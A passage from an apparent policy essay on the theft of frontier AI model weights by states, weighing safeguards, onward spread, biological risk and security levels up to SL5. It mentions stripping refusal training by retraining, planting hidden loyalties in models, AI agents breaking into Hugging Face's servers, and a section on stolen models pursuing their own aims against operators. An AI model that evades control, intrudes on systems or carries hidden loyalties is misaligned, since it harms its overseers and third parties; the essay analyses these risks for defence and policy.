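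In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier criticises Anthropic for withholding details and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about Mythos, early access gives defenders less of a head start, but a state would also gain less by stealing it.

Patches are scarce mostly because there are too few people to write them. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a survey of 23 critical open-source projects, of which 11 had only one or two maintainers. Nick Wellnhofer, who maintained libxml2, a program that many operating systems use to read files, stepped down in September 2025 after years of work for little income. Paying more people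 to do this work would cost little compared with training a frontier model. Lohn suggests that whoever finds a flaw may also have to write and test the patch.

### Installing the patch, and getting in without a flaw

A software patch protects only the organisations that install it. Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws listed in a US government catalogue because attackers are known to use them. In 2025 the organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of these flaws, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days. Repairs were this slow even for flaws known to be dangerous, so a sudden increase in newly discovered ones could make the delays worse.

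Even installing patches immediately would often be too late. Google's researchers track the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack that uses the flaw. This was 63 days in 2018. By 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, it had fallen to an estimated minus seven, which means that attacks began on average a week before the patch came out. The average leaves out flaws that nobody exploited, including any that defenders found and fixed in time, so it is not evidence against programmes like Glasswing, which try to find flaws before attackers do.

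Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, found that state spies also favour routers and similar devices, which are hard to monitor because they cannot run ordinary security software. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that such groups went undetected for a median of 122 days. Intruders using one tool, BRICKSTORM, stayed for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep activity records for only 90. Patching the original flaw does not remove an intruder already inside, and BRICKSTORM often survives restarts and standard clean-up.

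Many attackers break in without using a software flaw. Flaws gave attackers entry in 32 per cent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. Other intruders tricked staff over the telephone or used access that someone else had already gained. If every flaw disappeared, attackers who rely on flaws would switch to these methods, and a stolen model could help them by writing convincing messages in any language. Requiring a second proof of identity at login and limiting what each employee can reach would make such attacks harder. Lohn attributes most major past intrusions to failures to take basic precautions like these, and hopes that AI can guide defenders through the fixes.

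Rewriting old programs in memory-safe languages could protect them for longer than patching one flaw at a time. Many of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data in the wrong part of memory. Memory-safe languages prevent most of these errors, including ones nobody has found yet, so a stolen model would have fewer left to discover. Anthropic mentions such rewriting as one use for Mythos Preview, though replacing the software in power stations and banks would take years.

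Some attacks would still succeed, but preparing for them would reduce what a state gains. Bernardi and colleagues note that state-level cyberattacks have already cut off electricity in Ukrainian cities, and they recommend spare capacity and rehearsals for restarting the grid. A state planning wartime sabotage would achieve less if power returned within an hour.

### Which aims each safeguard hinders

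The table below assumes that the attacker holds the weights. It rates safeguards inside the model on published tests, and outside defences as if governments and companies had put them fully in place, which favours the outside defences.

| Use of the stolen model | Refusal training, including tamper-resistant versions | Filtering of training data | Biodefence | Hardened software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
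| Faster AI research | Absent: the state can retrain the model | Absent: research needs general skills that developers keep | Absent: the work involves no pathogens | Absent: the work runs on the state's own computers |
| Hacking for espionage or sabotage | Absent: retraining restores the model's help | Absent: attack and repair need much the same skills | Absent: the targets are computers | Partial: there are fewer flaws to use, but spies can still trick staff |
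| Military planning and weapons | Absent: the state can retrain the model for its army | Partial: it can leave out pathogens but not planning | Partial: it weakens biological weapons only | Absent: planning and drone design need no break-in |
| Intelligence analysis and internal control | Absent: a retrained copy will compile any dossier | Absent: the work is mostly translation and summary | Absent: it does not affect surveillance | Partial: phones are harder to hack, but the state already holds much of the data |
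| Economic strength | Absent: models rarely refuse ordinary commercial work | Absent: developers keep the skills that customers buy | Absent: it does not affect industrial competition | Partial: trade secrets are harder to steal, but the model still helps industry |
| Biological attack by a small group | Partial: removal is cheap but takes some skill | Partial: lost knowledge is hard to restore, but documents can supply it | Strong: it can block the purchase of DNA and limit an outbreak | Absent: the attack does not depend on software flaws |
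| Cyberattack by a small group | Partial: removal is cheap but takes some skill | Absent: programming skill remains | Absent: the targets are computers | Partial: there are fewer flaws to use, but passwords can still be stolen |

These safeguards protect strongly only against a biological attack by a small group, the danger their supporters had most clearly in mind. None gives more than partial protection against the strategic aims, and none hinders the aim of faster AI research.

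The claim that theft-robust safeguards "do little" against strategic aims is therefore right about most of what a state does on its own computers, but too strong about hacking. There is also better evidence that states want stolen models for hacking than for any other use. Paying for patches and giving defenders early access to strong models would give real protection to a government mainly worried about espionage and sabotage over the next year or two, but almost none to one mainly worried that a rival will use a stolen model to overtake it in AI research.

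## Could a theft by a state still end in mass-casualty misuse?

A state that stole a model for its hackers or AI researchers might lose it to another thief, give it to an ally or publish it. Some states may also want biological weapons themselves. These possibilities are the main reply to the argument against theft-robust safeguards, which rests on the assumption that the state that steals a model will be the one to use it. The strength of this reply depends on how likely each route is, and on whether the safeguards would still work once the model reached its final user.

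### Who would end up with the model?

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models that might help people with basic scientific training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The standard no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's refusals on almost any subject, than from a theft. The policy also excluded states that target the company specifically, because Anthropic expected its tests to confirm that the model would not add meaningfully to the harm they could do.

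Later that month, an AI safety researcher objected that people will steal models that become valuable for other reasons, and that the copies may then spread widely. The biological risk would grow as people found better ways to draw out a model's abilities, such as further training or software that lets it work through long tasks. A developer can block a jailbreak once it learns of one but cannot recall a stolen file. The policy required a full reassessment after six months' worth of such improvements and left a margin in case someone stole the model in the months after testing, but a thief could keep improving the copy for years.

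The same critic had some sympathy for Anthropic's view that security mattered little for this level of biological risk, and thought theft was more serious for models that could speed up AI research. So although the critic supported this reply, they did not treat it as the main reason to worry about theft.

Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, ranked the dangers in the opposite order in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model would lose its value once newer ones overtook it. Nevo thought this mattered for competition between countries, though a theft might still give the thief years of advantage. But he was most concerned that someone would use a model "to do something terrible", which a better model elsewhere would not prevent.

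He worried especially about biology, which he considered the most plausible means of killing people on a global scale. He acknowledged that he might be biased, since much of his work is on biosecurity. He listed terrorists, rogue states and anarchist hackers among the people who might misuse a model. Less than a month after GPT-4 came out, someone had used it to build ChaosGPT, a program with the goal of destroying humanity. The program did not get far and may have been a stunt.

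If Nevo is right, staying ahead in AI doesn't protect against mass-casualty misuse, because a terrorist doesn't need the best model. The remaining options would then be to prevent the theft or prepare for its consequences.

### A second theft

A state that steals a model has to protect it from other thieves, and even powerful governments fail to protect their secrets. Nevo described an operation that began in 2019 and was probably run by a group working for Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group hid a backdoor in updates from SolarWinds, which makes network-management software. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the group planted malware in more than 200 of them, including the US State Department, the Treasury and the Pentagon. The group had undetected access for about 14 months. Meanwhile, China was using a flaw in SolarWinds software to enter US agencies.

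The thieves in that case were states, which could also steal a model from a government that had stolen it. This would mostly spread the strategic danger to more countries. A terrorist group would need an easier target. RAND's scale puts well-resourced terrorist organisations two levels below the most capable states, so an intelligence agency with one copy on an isolated network could probably keep them out.

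But one isolated copy would be of limited use. To speed up AI research or design weapons, the state would have to share the model with companies and institutes, some of them less careful. Nevo illustrated the risk with 50 employees who can each read the weights. If each has a 98 per cent chance of not leaking them, the chance that nobody does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little over a third. If the figure for each person were 99.9 per cent, the chance of no leak would rise to 95 per cent with 50 people, but with 1,000 people it would again be a little over a third.

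A spy agency can vet its staff and punish leaks more harshly than a company can. But it would still have to run the model on machine-learning software, which Nevo considers even less secure than most other software. A second theft is therefore plausible within a few years of heavy use, though nobody has good evidence for estimating the odds.

### Gifts to allies and proxies

A government that would not sell a model might still give it to an ally for political reasons. Russia and North Korea signed a strategic partnership treaty in June 2024. According to NK News (2025), the US State Department thinks cooperation under it could violate Russia's obligations to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. If Russia is willing to risk that, it might also share a stolen model, which no treaty covers in the same way.

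Armed groups would have uses for a copy of a model's weights. Anthropic found a cell in northern Yemen using Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, including a planned ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but a cell with its own copy of the weights could have kept using the model.

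But a patron could help such a group without giving it the weights. The patron could run the model on its own servers and let the group send requests, keeping the same control that a company has over its customers. A government that wanted influence over its proxies would probably prefer this arrangement. The group could still do serious harm with this access, but neither it nor anyone else would get a copy of the weights from the patron.

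Methods for using a model spread more easily than its weights. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the automated attack method of the Chinese group GTG-1002 among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Free software now reproduces much of it. Some attackers may have developed the method independently. Either way, a state's head start in using a model may be brief, even if it guards the weights well.

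### Publication, open or disguised

Publishing the weights would give the most people access to the model. In 2023, someone published the weights of Meta's first Llama model, apparently on their own initiative. Nevo did not consider this a major security failure, because Meta was giving the model to almost anyone who asked and planned to release it anyway.

As Banerjee argued, a state has little reason to publish a stolen model under its original name. But private distillation, which could hide a theft from paying customers, would also hide it if a Chinese company released the copy as an ordinary open-weight model. This could happen without the state intending any wider harm, or even treating the release as a security decision.

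In a disguised release, the company making the new model would decide what it refuses, so the original refusal training might not carry over. Data filtering would hold up better, because a model that never learned a subject cannot pass knowledge of it to another model.

Once the new weights were public, nobody could control their use. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after that point, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. A RAND team led by Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist, recently tested several open-weight models. The team found their capabilities quite comparable to those of frontier models and their safeguards cheap and easy to remove (RAND, *Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, 2026).

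If, as this finding suggests, anyone can already download a model nearly as good as the stolen one, publishing the stolen weights would mainly bring the danger forward by about half a year. But if the developer had withheld the model or put unusually strict biological safeguards on it, publishing it could release abilities that no open-weight model yet has.

Publication would also help some defenders. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because Claude's safeguards had blocked the work, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The benefit is clearest for cyber defence. A biological attack needs only one successful user, and defenders would still need time to produce a vaccine, even with a better model.

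### States that want biological weapons

Some states have wanted biological weapons enough to break a treaty. According to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, the Soviet Union and Iraq both ran offensive programmes in violation of the convention, which has no formal verification system.

The US government believes such programmes still exist. In its arms control report, the U.S. State Department (2025) included entries on China, North Korea, Iran and Russia under the convention, and judged that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes the department's assessment that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, with capabilities since at least the 1960s. In the previous year's report, the department judged that North Korea could genetically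 engineer biological products for military use, according to Asia News Network's *North Korea can genetically engineer biological military products* (2024).

The department also has concerns about research in Iran, and reported that China's military was using AI in biological and toxin research with possible military applications, according to The Washington Times (2025). An earlier report found that Russia, China and North Korea were failing to meet their commitments under the convention, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. These are one government's judgements of its rivals, and outsiders can hardly check them without inspections.

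We therefore can't assume that states have only other uses for a stolen model. But a weapons programme doesn't prove that a state intends to cause mass deaths. A government may want the weapons to deter an enemy, assassinate individuals or use on a battlefield, and it would have good reason not to release a contagious disease that could spread back to its own cities. Still, a programme meant only for deterrence can have an accident or have a pathogen stolen, so helping it adds risk even if the government never orders an attack.

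### What a model would add for trained specialists

Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold for dangerous help to state programmes. A model would cross that threshold if it could raise a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to nearly the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons team. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. In September 2026, it could no longer give that assurance about its current models.

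The cases Anthropic published then show that users did want help, but that the models gave only modest help. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu in mammals. Safeguards on the stronger models confined the researcher to the weakest ones, which mostly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design. Another user had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. Such research can also lead to vaccines, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

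Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called its findings "chilling examples", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, according to a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026).

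States also have substitutes for a stolen model. A platform that relayed Claude to virologists in unsupported countries, some of them at military institutions, sent the requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. A state that wants help with biology may therefore gain little by stealing Claude, unless Claude is much better at the work.

RAND's Guerra points out that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack. A state with laboratories and trained staff has already overcome many of the practical obstacles that remain, so a model would mainly help it with design, analysis and planning. The gain would probably be largest for a state that has laboratories but few first-rate scientists, which may be true of North Korea. Russia probably has more expertise of its own.

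A model could also make a programme easier to hide. Biopreparat ran much of the Soviet biological weapons programme and employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director, defected to the United States in 1992 and described how scientists learned the programme's purpose only after promotion to an inner circle. If a model did some of the researchers' work, a state would need fewer people, any of whom might become suspicious or defect.

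### A thief that loses control

A stolen model could also cause harm that the thief never intended. Some safety researchers fear that a future model might pursue its own aims and work against the people running it. In an online exchange, one researcher argued that such a model would probably be capable enough for leading intelligence services to want to steal it. Any precautions the developer had taken on its own servers would not contain the stolen copy.

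The thief would need its own precautions, which take time and money. A state that stole a model because it was behind would be tempted to skimp on them. It might also lack the developer's test results and so not know which behaviour to watch for. Even developers sometimes lose control of their models, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

One reply in the exchange was that a thief would not want to lose control of its model either, and would copy any precautions it knew about. The first researcher found this somewhat reassuring but would not rely on it much, since some governments might not take the danger seriously until it was too late.

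Another participant suggested that things might still go well after China stole a model and used it heavily, if China and the United States agreed to slow down and took enough care that neither lost control of it. This participant thought the situation would be much worse, though not obviously hopeless, if several thieves had the model. A third warned that a theft could also push the victim into a war or into building more powerful models before it could make them safe.

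No state is confirmed to have stolen a frontier model, so there is no case of a thief losing control of one. The danger also depends on models more capable and less obedient than those now on sale, which makes this the most speculative of the routes, but it could arise even if the state had good intentions.

### Reasons to guard a stolen model

States have strong reasons to keep a stolen model to themselves. It gives them less of an advantage in hacking once others can use it to find the same flaws, and less in research if rivals have the same extra labour. Passing it on would increase the chance that the victim discovered the theft, which could bring sanctions or retaliation. Anyone who got a copy could also use it to attack the thief's own power stations and cities. Deliberate spread is therefore unlikely, especially to terrorists, whom a government cannot reliably control.

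A state's incentives to prevent misuse offer less protection against a second theft, a careless employee or a company that publishes a distilled version for profit. They also weaken if the government is close to collapse or fighting a war it expects to lose, because it then has less to fear from exposure.

Preventing the first theft would close all these routes at once and deny the state its strategic uses of the weights. This is the best answer to the reply, because it makes the danger of onward spread another reason for better security. But Anthropic has since written that high robustness against misuse by state-level actors would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. If theft remains likely, closing the routes one by one is still useful.

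### Which safeguards would still help?

The risk of a mass-casualty attack after a theft is roughly the chance of the theft, times the chance that the copy spreads, times the chance that someone then uses it successfully for such an attack. If those chances were 50, 20 and 5 per cent, for example, the overall risk would be 0.5 per cent. Better security that halved the chance of theft would halve the overall risk, as would vaccines and DNA screening that halved the chance of a successful attack. Better security would also reduce the strategic danger, while vaccines and screening would also protect against misuse of open-weight models, which are available without theft.

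Some theft-robust safeguards would give little protection on these routes. A state would probably remove refusal training soon after the theft, for its own convenience, so anyone who later got its copy would get a model without refusals. The limited protection that refusals give against a small group would then disappear, because the state would already have done the difficult work of removing them. Tamper-resistant versions would help only if the state couldn't remove them either, and Guerra thinks it is unclear whether developers will ever make safeguards that resist tampering.

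Filtering would last better, because a state that stole a model for programming or AI research would have no particular reason to teach it about pathogens. The gap in the model's knowledge would therefore probably remain in copies that spread by accident. A state with a biological weapons programme might fill that gap, but most of the likely routes to terrorists do not involve such a programme.

Biodefence would help on every route that ends in a biological attack, though DNA screening would do little against a state with its own laboratories. Guerra adds another defence, the ability to identify who was responsible for an attack, which could deter a government that might lose cities and armed forces in retaliation. Governments already have reason to pay for these defences. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, reports that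 developers and government institutes treat AI-assisted biological or chemical terrorism as a credible concern.

The possibility that weights stolen by a state will spread to others therefore strengthens the case for filtering and biodefence, but adds little to the case for refusal training. It would justify moving a lot of money out of security only if better security could barely reduce the chance of the first theft.

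## Can the weights be kept from a top-tier state?

Critics of theft-robust safeguards recommend secrecy, but secrecy protects only developers who can achieve it. At the end of 2026, no frontier developer had shown that it could protect its weights from a top-priority operation by a top-tier state, and probably none could. Engineers may already know how to build a small, isolated data centre that would withstand such an operation. Protecting a company that trains models, experiments on them and sells access to them is much harder. The people working on that problem hope companies will have the option of such protection by 2028 or 2029, which may be too late for the first models that need it.

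### What SL5 would take

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. It did not believe that off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its SL5 benchmark therefore keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies that serve customers, and requires supervision of everyone who goes near them. If an urgent fault takes the model offline, the company must leave it offline rather than connect an outside device to repair it. RAND left out measures that would need novel research, so the obstacles it saw were mainly engineering, cost and inconvenience.

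The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the measures that would slow a company down. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with authorised access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, which some considered extremely useful and others thought would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work.

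A rough calculation shows why they could disagree. If a model's file is three terabytes and only one gigabyte a day can leave, copying the file out takes 3,000 days, or more than eight years. The same limit allows about 250,000 answers a day of 1,000 tokens each, at roughly four bytes per token. That could be enough for a research team, but not for a service with millions of customers. Raising the limit to 100 gigabytes a day would allow 25 million answers, but the weights could then leave in a month. A thief could also shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, and the limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

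### Where security stood in late 2026

The most detailed plan comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, its participants include decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers and national security leaders. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft of the task force's standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

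They mainly consider a company that has almost automated its AI research. They argue that by then, more of a model's value comes from the research it does inside the company and less from customers, so the company would lose less by taking its best model off the internet. The draft would keep such models in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility, on a network with no outside connections. Only tested and approved code would run there, and a physical limit on outgoing data should keep the weights in even if other defences fail.

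Several parts of this plan don't exist yet. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some of the protection for data in use depends on a separate processor that an attacker might control, and chip makers' security designs generally don't account for physical attacks. Adding security features to a chip takes years. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an enemy has tampered with. If encrypted links between distant sites prove too weak against a state, staff would have to carry large amounts of data on encrypted disks, which might rule out training one model across several data centres.

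In August 2026, RAND was more optimistic about a narrower task, securing facilities that only run finished models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technology is enough to build such facilities to SL5 now. They would have limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on entry, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials. RAND was still calling for detailed designs and prototypes, so nobody has yet tested the idea against a real attacker. The developer would also have to train the model somewhere else, where a spy could take the weights.

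Most companies were far from reaching even SL4. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish put most of them at SL2 or SL3 in 2024 and thought SL5 could take five years of research and development. That would mean 2029, close to the Task Force's date. The 2026 break-ins at Anthropic and OpenAI did not reach the weights, but they suggest that everyday security remained weak.

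AI companies also face the risk of theft by their own staff. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that a US court convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In October, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before leaving Anthropic in September, says he is 90 per cent sure that Chinese spies are already inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* gives no evidence for his estimate.

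### How companies planned to protect research models

Before 2026, three leading developers had already linked AI research ability to weight security in their safety policies. AI Lab Watch, a publication that follows AI companies' safety practices, compared the policies:

- Google DeepMind recommended roughly SL4 for a model that could do AI research almost without people, and roughly SL3 for one slightly less capable.
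- OpenAI set a "Critical" threshold for a model that could, among other things, produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. It promised to define a matching security standard later.
- Anthropic planned to protect a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress against theft by states, but had not yet specified how.

This suggests that the companies had noticed the argument's central mismatch. They did not rely only on refusals or filters to prevent misuse of a research model, because a thief could remove them. The evidence is limited, since the companies also required weight security for models that could help with weapons, and some at Anthropic thought its policy might require resistance to state-backed jailbreaks too. But it does show that they considered weight security necessary for models that could transform AI research.

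AI Lab Watch considered the planned levels far too low. It wanted SL5 in place by the time a model helped a company as much as making every employee ten times faster would. It estimated that such a model would make overall progress only about three times faster, because computing power matters more than labour. It also thought a company could not get from ordinary security to SL5 in much less than two years, so preparations had to start well before the model existed.

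A company acting alone would fall behind its rivals, and even if all of them promised SL5, none could easily prove it had kept its promise. All three policies allowed the developer to lower its standards if a rival went ahead without similar protection. AI Lab Watch therefore concluded that strong security required coordination.

### Why Anthropic dropped its implied commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic issued a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The old version implied that the company would pause if it could not protect certain future models from states. The new one instead recommends industry-wide rules that would require developers to make a case that their risks are low. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of its own security and safety goals, which it considers ambitious but achievable.

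Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting and explained it the same day in a personal account. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and RAND thanked him for contributing to its 2024 report. He is not a neutral judge of what Anthropic should do. He works for the company and is married to its co-founder and president, which gives him a large financial stake, according to *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview by 80,000 Hours.

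People generally understood Anthropic's old policy to require state-proof security for models that could greatly help state weapons programmes or dramatically accelerate AI research. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of building such a model within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be much the same, for example by using models only in very limited settings.

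He opposed Anthropic pausing alone. He argued that some rivals would treat a pause as a chance to win, and that governments would probably not take it as proof of danger. A developer may lose confidence that its model is safe long before it has evidence that would convince anyone else. He did not rule out a pause in other circumstances, but did not want the company to promise one in advance.

Karnofsky also thought the commitment was affecting judgement inside the company. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed the threshold, it might have to stop work, which created pressure to conclude that the model had not crossed it or that the defences were on schedule. He did not think anyone had made an unreasonable decision, but he had felt the pressure himself. The goal seemed to him too remote to motivate people. They could gamble on long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope the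 requirement would not apply soon.

In 2023 he already doubted that companies could keep states out if very powerful AI arrived soon, but he thought it was worth agreeing on the goal and working out the rest later. By 2026 he had a better sense of how hard the task was and no longer wanted a company to bind itself to it. He still considered weight security extremely important and thought Anthropic's limits on outgoing data were a reasonable investment. But he worried that concentrating on the weights had taken effort away from ordinary precautions that help against many kinds of attack.

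A long pause would have cost Anthropic a lot of money, so his financial interest is a reason for caution. But his view on whether SL5 was achievable in time fits RAND's 2024 judgement and the Task Force's schedule, though Anthropic staff contributed to the Task Force's work. His claim that a pause would do little good is harder to check. He regretted the lack of political will, but critics replied that companies help to create it. They argued that if Anthropic had said loudly that competition was forcing it to give up a necessary protection, it might have won support for rules that bound everyone. One critic added that people in AI safety had made bad strategic decisions because they believed the original commitment.

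Anthropic halted pre-training for a little over a month, which shows that a company can stop some of its work for the sake of security, but Karnofsky was talking about years.

### Ten companies and one thief

In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky had already questioned whether preventing theft should come first. He distinguished confidentiality, which means keeping attackers from obtaining a company's secrets, from integrity, which means keeping them from tampering with its systems. Copying a model breaches confidentiality, while planting a hidden loyalty in it, so that it secretly serves someone else, breaches integrity.

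Karnofsky imagined ten companies with similarly capable models. If three of them had perfect protection against theft, a state would steal from one of the other seven, so there would be little benefit until all ten were secure. Protecting integrity at only three companies would still help, because if an attacker sabotaged the other seven, customers could move to the three reliable suppliers. He was therefore considering a shift in emphasis from confidentiality to integrity, although many of the same measures serve both.

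The ten companies are unlikely to all keep a state out. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all ten succeeded would be only about 35 per cent.

But the example assumes that the ten models are nearly interchangeable, which is the case where theft adds least. If only one company had a research model far ahead of the rest, protecting that company would deny the state most of what it wanted, whatever happened at the other nine. Integrity cannot replace confidentiality for this purpose, since a state can use a reliable stolen model as well as its developer can.

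### Which models would a state manage to steal?

In early 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted in *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* that the answer would change as models improved. His forecast assumed that very capable AI would arrive soon.

| What the model can do | Security he expected | Result he expected |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up AI research labour tenfold | SL3 or lower | Easy to steal, if a state makes it enough of a priority |
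| Outperform top human experts | SL4 or lower | Probably stolen |
| Far exceed human ability | Better, partly because AI has worked on it | Probably not stolen, though states may try harder than ever before |

Greenblatt expected the United States to do the same to China if Chinese companies took the lead and kept their models private. He thought that once both sides had the same models, the main difference between them would be their supply of chips.

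These are one person's estimates, and nobody has been able to test them because even the most generous figures for 2026 put engineers' gain from AI at about fourfold. The hopeful last line depends on AI helping defenders more than attackers. AI could review code, watch for intruders and prove that critical programs behave as intended, but it cannot do much to speed up constructing a building or manufacturing a new chip, so the Task Force has good reason to begin with facilities and hardware.

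Even if Greenblatt is right about the last stage, good security might come too late. A state that had already stolen a model as good as its best researchers could use it to build a successor, and would have less need to steal the developer's next model. His forecast gives developers a reason to protect the earlier models too, although he expected developers to fail to do so.

### Brundage's case against fatalism

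The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage uses "security doomers" for people who think that companies can't protect AI from the best state attackers, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He agrees with much of their case in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. Attackers need to succeed only once. Iran took great care over its Natanz uranium plant, yet the United States and Israel sabotaged it in an operation that reportedly cost about a billion dollars. Brundage also rejects some traditional remedies, such as requiring a security clearance for everyone at a frontier company, because those companies depend on many non-US citizens.

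He suggests that companies protect fewer things more strictly. He doubts they can keep most research methods secret, but thinks they can protect the weights, because the file is large and most people who use a model, including most researchers, never need to handle it. A company could let these people send requests to the model, and even fine-tune it, through a narrow, closely monitored connection. It would apply the strictest controls only to its most important models.

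Brundage points to two precedents. Governments have kept nuclear weapons both safe from thieves and ready for use. The organisations that vouch for websites' identities routinely protect private keys that could be worth billions to a criminal, even though much of the world's online trade depends on them every day.

Both comparisons have limits. A stolen warhead is missing from its bunker, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place. A private key is tiny and can stay inside a sealed device that performs one simple operation, but a frontier model runs on many chips, and its developer keeps changing the software around it. RAND recommended developing similar sealed devices for AI, which would make the second comparison much closer, but the chips described in the Task Force's draft still fall short of that.

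He also argues that companies need not each bear the full cost. Governments could fund confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside the chip processing it, and companies could share designs for safe connections to a model. Almost all of RAND's experts agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, so funding it is a sensible use of public money. The national sprint that Nevo proposes would go further and cover all of SL5.

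Brundage wants to make stealing a model much more expensive than building an equivalent one. That would discourage a thief who could do either. But a state with too few chips might be unable to build an equivalent at any price, so it could rationally spend far more on the theft than the model cost to train.

### What imperfect security can achieve

Secrecy would be more valuable if every other safeguard failed against a state, but it would be no easier to achieve. No company has reached SL5, but lower levels of security can still delay a theft, make it more expensive or limit which model the thief takes.

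Delaying theft matters because a stolen model loses value as the state's own models catch up. In the earlier example, a state that was seven months behind gained more than two years' worth of unaided research by stealing a model that made its work 5.3 times faster. If better security delayed the theft by four months, the gain would fall to about 11 months' worth. A seven-month delay would eliminate it. The developer would have to protect each new model this way, but only until the state's own models caught up.

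If theft took more resources, a state would have to choose its targets. RAND estimated that each of the leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but runs only a handful of top-priority operations. A state would therefore have to use one of those few to steal from a company that had moved from SL3 to SL4. The move would also keep out governments that can't run such operations. A top-tier state might respond by stealing from a less careful company, as in Karnofsky's example, so this works best when all the companies with comparable models improve their security together.

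A developer with limited security may get the most from it by guarding one model very well. It could keep its best research model in an isolated enclave and accept weaker protection for the models it sells, which rivals can nearly match anyway. Thiergart and colleagues propose something close to this. The enclave would also prevent outsiders from distilling the research model, which weight security alone cannot do for a model on sale.

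The enclave would protect the methods behind the model less well than the weights. People who know the methods leave the enclave every day and change jobs, and a state with enough chips could use what they know to train a similar model. Researchers inside would also work more slowly, because fewer colleagues could help them and new code would take longer to get approved. A company would accept that delay only if it believed the model was worth more to a thief than the lost time was to the company, or if a government made its rivals accept the same delay.

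## Does a maintained lead protect, and what does it cost?

When a state steals a frontier model, the developer's country may still be protected if it has a better model by the time the thief can use the copy. This works only if thefts are rare, because a state that can steal each new model will never be far behind. A lead therefore depends on the same secrecy that it is supposed to make less necessary. A developer that must stay ahead also has less freedom to slow down when it doubts that its models are safe.

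### What a better model protects against

A lead helps most against hacking, because defenders with a newer model can repair flaws before a thief with an older model finds them. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos Preview to repair flaws in Firefox, though such repairs protect only those who install them.

A lead may also discourage attacks, since a government has less reason to use a stolen model against a country that can respond with a better one.

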